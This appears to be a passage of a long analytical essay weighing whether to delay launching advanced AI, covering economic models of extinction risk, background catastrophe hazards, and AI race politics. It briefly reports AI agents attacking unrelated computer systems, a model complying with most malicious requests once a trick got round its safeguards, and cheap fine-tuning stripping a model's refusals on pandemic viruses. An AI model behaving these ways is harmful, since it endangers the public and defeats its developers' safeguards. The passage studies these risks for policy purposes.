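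By that date, however, many of the people alive would be children and young adults born since the plan was made. If they counted too, the death rate might still be about 0.75 percent, and the population as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 6 percent. Bostrom notes a similar danger, that each new group of decision-makers could find its own reasons to delay the launch. If safety improved steadily, though, the delays would end once another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by dying during that year.

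## How economists weigh faster growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's model allows for life to be two or ten times as good after a launch, but he assumes those figures. Economists have tried to work out how much better off people would be if AI made them far richer, and how much extinction risk that would justify.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who must decide how long to run an AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year the AI also has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1 percent, and he chose such rapid growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

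### Why extra money loses value

The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people grow richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, written *γ*, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to her if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. People with a high *γ* avoid gambling with money, just as risk-averse people in Bostrom's model avoid gambling with years of life.

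Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and the value of a year with consumption *c* at

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* is 1, a case economists call log utility. The constant *ū* reflects how much people value being alive. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, this gives 6 + ln *c* for log utility and 7 − 1/*c* for a risk aversion of 2.

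Log utility has no upper limit, but with the second formula, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. If *γ* is 2 and someone's consumption doubles, the value of a year of her life rises from 6 to 13 times her annual consumption. With log utility, it rises only to about 6.7 times.

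### How long to run a dangerous AI

Another year of running the AI raises consumption by a proportion *g*, with a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times annual consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that ratio is 10. Jones finds that she would make these choices:

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
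| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so she never turns the AI on, even with log utility.

People with different incomes would also choose differently. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, so she would run the AI even at a 2 percent yearly risk. But the formula fails for people who consume less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, because it gives their lives a negative value. Much of humanity lives on less than that.

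Jones also leaves out growth that would happen without AI. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly log utility and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk she accepts from about 31 to 14 percent.

### When AI also saves lives

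In Jones's second model, the planner either deploys AI permanently or never deploys it. Deployment carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
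| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, halving mortality justifies far more extinction risk than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because a person can die of cancer or because of AI, and she cares about the total risk. He assumes that mortality would fall from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With his discounting, this makes the future a third more valuable, so the planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for it even if nobody became richer.

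Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lower mortality, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many more generations would enjoy longer lives.

These figures leave out the option of launching later, as does Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. They therefore do not show how much risk is worth accepting to avoid a year's delay. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

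### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and use a 3 percent discount rate. With log utility, which is equivalent to a risk aversion of 1, their planner accepts a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. The risk she accepts falls to 0.28 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5 and to about one in 90,000 at a risk aversion of 2.

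Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones mostly because they place a much higher value on being alive. They measure consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's figure for average consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same calculation would give an acceptable risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out launching AI.

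A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may decide for everyone, and their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. Jones (2025) wonders in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, they could sincerely favour a launch that most people would reject, even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

### What a year of lost growth is worth

Jones's formulas can also be used to estimate the loss from a one-year delay. Suppose an average American has 40 years left to live, and AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year throughout that time. A one-year delay would leave her about 8 percent poorer in every later year than she would have been without it.

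Suppose a delay leaves a woman with 40 years to live 8 percent poorer in each of them. With log utility, this costs her about 0.08 units of well-being a year, however rich she becomes, or about 3.2 units in total. Her remaining life is worth 320 units, because the value of a year rises from 6 units to 10 and averages 8. Lowering her risk of death by one percentage point is therefore worth 3.2 units, which almost exactly offsets the loss from the delay.

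With a risk aversion of 2, the loss shrinks every year as she grows richer and totals only about 0.8 units. Her remaining life is worth 270 units, so the one-percentage-point fall in risk is worth 2.7 units. The table converts these amounts to dollars using the value of a dollar to her today.

| | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from a year's delay | $126,000 | $31,000 |
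| Gain from a 1-point fall in the risk of death | $128,000 | $108,000 |
| Fall in risk that offsets the delay | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay lowers a launch risk of 20 percent by two percentage points, which makes the delay worthwhile for both the person with log utility and the more risk-averse person. The same delay lowers a launch risk of 5 percent by half a point, which makes it worthwhile only for the more risk-averse person.

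The threshold also depends on the growth rate. If AI raised growth only to 4 percent, a 0.3 percentage point fall in extinction risk would justify a year's delay even with log utility. Someone who consumes half the average would need a fall of 0.6 points at a risk aversion of 2, because extra money is worth more to her. The example leaves out any deaths AI would have prevented during the year. Counting them would raise all these thresholds.

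Houlden examined a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from running the AI from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He found that the pause helped only when risk aversion was low and either people discounted the future little or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In his other cases, the delay to growth outweighed the added safety.

But Houlden's assumptions seem to favour the six-month pause for more risk-averse people too. At a risk aversion of 2, with AI growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of either 2 or 4 percent, a pause that achieves the larger cut raises total welfare by about 0.2 percent. People lose only a small part of the benefit from AI, because they still live through the six months and enjoy ordinary growth. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, and in August 2025 he reported an error in the code for that calculation. The corrected code finds worthwhile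 pauses that the original missed.

### Spending money instead of time

A government could also try to lower the risk by paying for more safety work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

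In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Across ten million simulations with other inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

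These percentages look too high. On his own inputs, spending a year's GDP on safety would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure benefits in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look as if it costs a tenth of what it does. Some spending could still be well worthwhile, since the first few billion dollars might remove far more risk per dollar than he assumes. His estimate that a one-percentage-point fall in risk is worth $100,000 per person does not depend on this part of the model, and it is close to the $108,000 in the example above.

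In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) doubts that societies would pay nearly this much to prevent extinction. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the danger from asteroids, which implies it valued an American life at only about $0.75 million. But she also cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, so the low spending may reflect neglect by governments more than indifference to extinction. Each country also has a reason to leave the expense to others, since everyone benefits when one country makes the world safer.

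### Waiting to learn

People may learn how dangerous the technology is during a delay, even if nobody makes it safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy that can adopt a fast-improving technology one sector at a time. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

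Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with a 20 percent probability that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After one quiet year that probability falls to 18.4 percent, and after ten years to 8.4 percent. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to happen soon, how likely the sector is to be unable to stop using the technology, and how much damage it would then suffer.

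The best course in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. The planner has no risk aversion and is cautious only because some mistakes are irreversible.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth from the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. If its benefits will keep growing for a long time, starting a little later loses only a small share of them. This weakens the common argument that AI's enormous benefits are a reason to hurry.

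But the model assumes that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people learn about harms by using AI in the real world. Learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it, because they discover problems sooner and can respond to them.

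If a fault occurs once in a million uses, a laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, while the public would encounter it about ten times in ten million uses. Delaying the system's release would mostly delay the discovery of its faults. This is a good argument against delay if each failure does limited damage and the developer can withdraw or repair the system.

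It does not carry over to a launch that might kill everyone, and neither does Barnett's comparison with aeroplanes and lifts. Simply waiting would not help much either, because an unlaunched AI has had no chance to cause a disaster, so the absence of one is no evidence that it is safe. To learn about its dangers, researchers would have to test it under containment or study weaker systems whose failures people can survive. A year's delay is therefore more valuable if it holds back the dangerous launch but leaves those weaker systems in use.

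## Other catastrophes that could strike during the year

While developers hold back advanced AI, a nuclear war could break out, someone could release an engineered virus, or an asteroid could hit. If safe advanced AI would have prevented the disaster, waiting for it was a mistake. This is the state-risk argument for speed. The calculations so far have mostly used a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year for these dangers. That number was chosen only for convenience, so it matters what people who study the dangers estimate the hazard to be.

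### Estimates of extinction risk

Only natural dangers have a record long enough to learn from. Aschenbrenner and Trammell cite a 2019 study that used the history of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species to estimate that humanity has less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of going extinct from natural causes. If each year of safety work removes 10 percent of launch risk, natural disasters alone would justify launching immediately only if launch risk were below about one in 87,000.

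Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are too new for this method, so estimates have to rely on judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods) to estimate the chance that fewer than 5,000 humans would be left by 2100. Williams reports their answers on pandemics in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

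The table converts these estimates into yearly rates, as if the risk were spread evenly over the period.

| Cause of extinction or existential catastrophe | Ord | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.03% | 0.013% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| Everything except AI | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.008% |

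For Ord, the last row combines all his causes other than AI, including one chance in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen. For the tournament, it shows the median estimate for all causes minus the median for AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median for all causes by 2100 as 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. Subtracting medians is crude, so the tournament figures in that row are rough.

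Ord's total is close to 0.1 percent, the figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. The tournament's experts estimated less than half of that, and the superforecasters less than a tenth. The two groups differed most on engineered pandemics, where the experts' estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Participants disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both lethal and contagious enough, and about why anyone would want a weapon they cannot aim.

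It is hard to know whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts because they studied existential risk. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

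For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, with safety progress of 10 percent a year, Binder's formula gives a break-even launch risk of about 0.9 percent using Ord's total, 0.4 percent using the experts' and 0.08 percent using the superforecasters'.

But these people also disagree about AI, and those who see more risk from other catastrophes see more risk from AI too. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over the century. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the tournament's experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. If these figures are used as a stand-in for launch risk, each is well above its own break-even point. Ord should want to wait as long as safety progress is faster than about 0.8 percent a year, the experts if it is faster than 1.3 percent, and the superforecasters if it is faster than 2.1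 percent. An argument for speed therefore has to show that AI is not much more dangerous than all the other threats combined, or that safety work achieves very little, and not just that AI is less dangerous than people fear.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Nuclear war is much more likely than human extinction from nuclear war. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) says that people who call nuclear war an existential risk do so carelessly, though he considers both its likelihood and its consequences highly uncertain.

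Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear experts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. The next table compares these with the tournament's estimates for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, again as yearly rates.

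| Event | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 2024 | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 2022 | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity | 2022 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogen kills a tenth of humanity | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters' two nuclear estimates are hard to reconcile. A war that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would also count as one that killed 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be more likely. Different groups made the two estimates, two years apart, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but estimates like these could easily be several times too high or too low.

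Other estimates are higher still. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent. David Gross puts the risk of nuclear war at 2 percent a year, though he regards this as a crude estimate, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within 35 years is about one half. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20 percent. No attack happened, but that doesn't refute the estimate.

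Putting one of these figures straight into the break-even formula would be a serious mistake. The formula compares the danger of waiting with the danger of a launch that could kill everyone, so a war that most people survive shouldn't count fully. A hazard of 2 percent a year gives a break-even launch risk of 17 percent, while the tournament experts' estimate of extinction by nuclear war gives 0.07 percent. A war with survivors may still deserve some weight, since a ruined world might recover badly or launch AI with less care.

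For people alive today, one can count expected deaths instead. A 0.25 percent yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people comes to 25,000 expected deaths a year. Even if the war killed a billion, the figure would be 2.5 million, compared with the 62 million people who die every year anyway. Adding a 0.1 percent extinction hazard to the actual death rate in Bostrom's model raises the break-even launch risk only from about 6 to about 7 percent. Someone who wants to launch early for the sake of people alive today is therefore relying mainly on AI to improve medicine, and hardly at all on AI to prevent wars and pandemics.

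The hazard also varies from year to year. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. A year's delay that coincided with either would be much more dangerous than a delay in an average year.

### Counting only the risk that AI would remove

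Binder assumed that a successful launch ends the background hazard. If it only reduces the yearly hazard from *d*₀ to *d*₁, humanity has no chance of surviving forever, with or without a launch, but one can still compare launch dates by humanity's expected survival time. After a successful launch, the expected survival time is 1/*d*₁ years.

The gains and losses from another year's wait are the same as in Bostrom's model for individuals, with hazards to humanity in place of death rates. The break-even launch risk is therefore

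*p*\* = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *r*).

This reduces to Binder's formula if *d*₁ is zero. The table uses a hazard of 0.1 percent before the launch and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard after a successful launch | Expected survival after it | Break-even launch risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 0.5% |
| 0.09% | 1,111 years | 0.1% |
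| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0 |

If AI halves the hazard from other catastrophes, the break-even risk is about half what Binder's rule gives. If AI leaves that hazard unchanged, even a large hazard is no reason to hurry.

Advanced AI could reduce some of these dangers more than others. It could probably find and deflect asteroids, but they add almost nothing to the total risk. It could speed up vaccine development and the detection of new diseases, which matters more because engineered pandemics are the largest named danger other than AI on Ord's list. The risk of nuclear war would be harder to reduce, because governments already know how to dismantle warheads and choose not to. An AI would have to change what governments want or make one side so strong that the others gave up, and trying to make one side that strong could start a war.

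Governments could also lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe before advanced AI is launched. The median expert in the nuclear survey thought that six policies together would halve it. The most popular was a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, which experts thought would lower the risk by a quarter on its own. They gave it only a 15 percent chance of being built, or 25 percent if someone spent $500 million promoting it. If it were built, a year's delay of AI would be safer, and AI would have less nuclear risk left to remove.

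### Whether safe AI would make the world safer

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence could make the other dangers worse even if it always did what its makers wanted. He thinks deep understanding of nature brings dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Some future discovery might be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, an AI that greatly speeds up science is likely to find it sooner and put it within reach of more people.

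Several other catastrophes could strike during a year's delay. Biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, said he knew a method of making a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it.

Some people would deliberately cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and its attacks killed dozens of people. According to one historian, the police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million. Nielsen thinks Aum was more competent than many other groups that wanted to end the world, and he worries that a superintelligence could make such competence much more common.

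Nielsen argues that an aligned AI's refusal to help is easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic viruses. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems without such limits. One careful developer can't prevent this, because others will build their own systems.

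In the formula, this means *d*₁ could be larger than *d*₀. If aligned AI raised the yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the break-even launch risk would be negative, because even a launch that was certain to go as planned would cut humanity's expected survival from 1,000 years to 500. One could equally include Nielsen's danger in the launch risk, by counting a launch as successful only if the world also survives what people do with the AI, but the danger should not be counted in both places.

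Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies have always dealt with dangerous inventions as they came along. They could control the equipment for making DNA, check orders for dangerous sequences, and use AI to help catch people who try to get round the rules. He expects this to work well at first but doubts it will keep working, because new capabilities may arrive faster than institutions can adapt and some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. In a postscript he gives a stronger version of the objection. Someone in 5000 BCE told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, but law and better government prevented it. He accepts that they helped a lot but thinks it foolish to assume they will improve fast enough again.

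A year's delay only postpones the dangerous discoveries by a year, so I would not treat this as a straightforward argument for delay. The delay helps if people spend the year on defences and institutions. Nielsen thinks most alignment research does not count as such work and may even do harm, since it makes AI products more attractive and so draws more money into the race. His example is the training method that made ChatGPT polite enough to sell. If he is right, there is less to gain both from launching early and from the kind of safety research that most advocates of delay have in mind.

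### The hazard during a pause

Existing AI may be raising the risk of other catastrophes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

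*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar estimate for attackers working alone. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a large number but only about one for every 5,000 deaths from all causes.

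These are estimates for epidemics far short of extinction. If the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic also rose fivefold, the tournament experts' figure for total hazard would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 percent a year. The break-even launch risk would rise from about 0.4 to 0.9 percent, if a launch would remove all of the hazard.

A pause would not end this danger because, as Gan points out, models already in use stay dangerous while development stops. But safeguards could remove most of it. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If extinction risk fell in the same proportion, the break-even launch risk would be back near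 0.4 percent. Safeguards are therefore a much safer way to reduce the risk of a pandemic during the pause than an early launch. Nielsen's doubt applies here too, since the safeguards work only as long as nobody releases an equally capable model without them.

### Whether the danger is temporary

The case for hurrying through a dangerous period depends on the period ending. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent that. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert this claim with little defence.

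Preventing a catastrophe is worth vastly more if a long safe period follows. If the yearly hazard instead stays at 0.1 percent forever, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and removing all risk for one year would add exactly one year. At a hazard of 1 percent, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and a year without risk still adds only one. So the view that the present is very dangerous and the future is enormously valuable requires the danger to be temporary.

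Even a modest chance that AI ends the danger can preserve most of the state-risk argument for speed, despite Thorstad's doubt. If AI were certain to leave the hazard unchanged, the break-even launch risk would be zero. But suppose a successful launch has a 10 percent chance of reducing the yearly hazard to one in a million, and otherwise leaves it at 0.1 percent. Expected survival after the launch is then about 101,000 years, nearly all of it from the cases where the hazard falls. The break-even launch risk is 0.98 percent, almost the same as if safety were guaranteed. This would not persuade someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries, because the extra years come much later.

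### Growth as a way out of danger

Aschenbrenner and Trammell give the most developed answer to Thorstad. They argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run, but that this depends on what causes the danger.

Under pure state risk, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress reduces risk by shortening the time spent at each level. Suppose humanity spends 50 years at an annual hazard of 0.1 percent and then 20 years at 0.3 percent before it reaches safety. Its total risk is about 10 percent. If it moves twice as fast, it reaches the more dangerous period sooner, but its total risk falls to about 5 percent. Stopping is the worst choice, since the hazard then continues forever. If no level of technology is safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying doesn't raise the risk.

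This result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace independent of other technology. In one version, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly, and none if it advances quickly. Advocates of a year's delay usually have this kind of case in mind, because they want safety research to continue while AI capabilities are delayed.

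The next version of the model adds a government that can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. People accept the danger while they are poor, but spend more on safety once extra consumption matters less to them. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, as pollution has done in some countries. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if relative risk aversion, the *γ* in Jones's model, is greater than 1. The model gives a reason to think the time of perils might end, which is what Thorstad asked for.

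In the main example, *γ* is 1.5 and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall after about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so delaying all technology by one year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. If launching an advanced AI adds a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would lower that risk to 18 percent, then waiting a year raises the overall chance of survival from 52.0 percent to about 53.2 percent, even after subtracting the harm from the delay.

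The last case is transition risk, where the danger comes from developing new technology. The yearly hazard is assumed to be proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, moving twice as fast doubles the hazard for half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, the hazard quadruples for half as long, so the total risk doubles. If *ζ* is below 1, moving faster lowers the total risk. But stopping altogether is safest when the danger comes only from new developments.

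A government that responds well can make speed safer here too, because faster progress gives it more reason to take precautions. With the values in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's main example, once the government has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as *ζ* is below 5. But this result depends partly on assuming that one precaution can protect against several experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses can do this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

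Aschenbrenner and Trammell would expect faster AI development to reduce total risk if AI speeds up technology across the board, the hazard does not grow much more than in proportion to the speed of progress, and governments balance consumption against safety well. They add that their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular parts of its development. Their result is therefore a good argument against slowing all technology for the sake of safety, but a much weaker one against postponing a dangerous launch by a year.

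The condition about governments is the hardest to believe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell themselves cite work arguing that governments do far less about existential risk than they should, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, one reader objected that wealth might not make countries more careful, because a country that fears conquest will spend money on dangerous weapons however rich it is.

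## Whether the political setting would be worse a year later

Politics can change launch risk during a year's delay, because that risk depends on who launches, how rushed they are and whether others cooperate.

Suppose the leading developer's launch risk is 20 percent, and a year of safety work would lower it to 18 percent. If political changes during that year also create a 10 percent chance that a developer with a launch risk of 30 percent launches first, the overall risk is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 30, or 19.2 percent. Waiting then lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points instead of 2. If the chance of losing the lead were about 17 percent, waiting would not lower the risk at all.

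The result depends on how much more careful one developer is than the other. If they are equally careful, losing the lead does not raise the risk of catastrophe, though governments may care a great deal about who wins. If the leader publishes its safety work and this lowers the rival's risk from 30 to 27 percent, the overall risk is 18.9 percent.

One can add politics to Binder's rule as a yearly drift, *a*, the amount by which political changes raise launch risk each year. It is negative if politics makes a launch safer. The break-even launch risk becomes

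*p*\* = (*d* + *a*) / (*d* + *r*).

The table uses safety progress of 10 percent a year. The middle column assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent. The last column applies the same change to Bostrom's formula for people alive today, using the actual death rate.

| Effect of politics on launch risk each year | Break-even risk for humanity's survival | Break-even risk for people alive today |
| --- | --- | --- |
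| Lowers it by 0.5 points | None: always wait | 1.6% |
| No effect | 1% | 6% |
| Raises it by 0.5 points | 6% | 10% |
| Raises it by 1 point | 11% | 15% |
| Raises it by 2 points | 21% | 24% |

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, a political drift of one percentage point a year matters about ten times as much as the background hazard. Someone who expects politics to get worse could therefore want to launch advanced AI at a level of risk that a more optimistic person would never accept, even if the two agreed about safety research and every other danger.

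### If a rival catches up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI capabilities by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

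A year-long American halt could therefore use up the whole lead, but a shorter one would not. If the lead is six months and takes a year to close, China gains about half a month for every month the United States waits, so a three-month pause would leave a lead of four and a half months. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it, provided American officials could see this coming. IFP wants intelligence agencies to get better at collecting and analysing information on foreign AI.

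The AI Futures Project thinks American companies could end up further ahead of China by holding back capabilities while they rushed to improve security. The companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once.

Anthropic wants the United States to widen its AI lead over China. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, says the lead is "at least several months" and that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. It cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. With a two-year lead, American developers could pause for a year and still be ahead. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial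 reason to favour these controls.

Losing the lead to China makes a catastrophe more likely only if Chinese developers are less careful or more rushed than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These tests are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but weaker evidence about who would lose control of a superintelligence. The agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

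A close rival can also make the leader's own launch more dangerous. Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models with fewer safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A pause that shrank the lead to a few weeks could therefore increase that danger even if China never got ahead.

### Why fear of a careless rival speeds up the race

A country may launch advanced AI first even when it knows that the launch is too dangerous. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why with a model of two countries that can each launch. A launch costs *I* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, it is worth *V* to the country that launched and nothing to the other. If it fails, both countries lose *D*.

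The country that launches first can expect

*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *D* − *I*,

and the other country can expect

−(1 − *q*) × *D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Each country would rather go first whenever *q* × *V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose a launch costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of success. The table shows how valuable AI has to be before each decision-maker launches it.

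| Decision-maker | If a catastrophe costs each country 20 | If it costs each country 100 |
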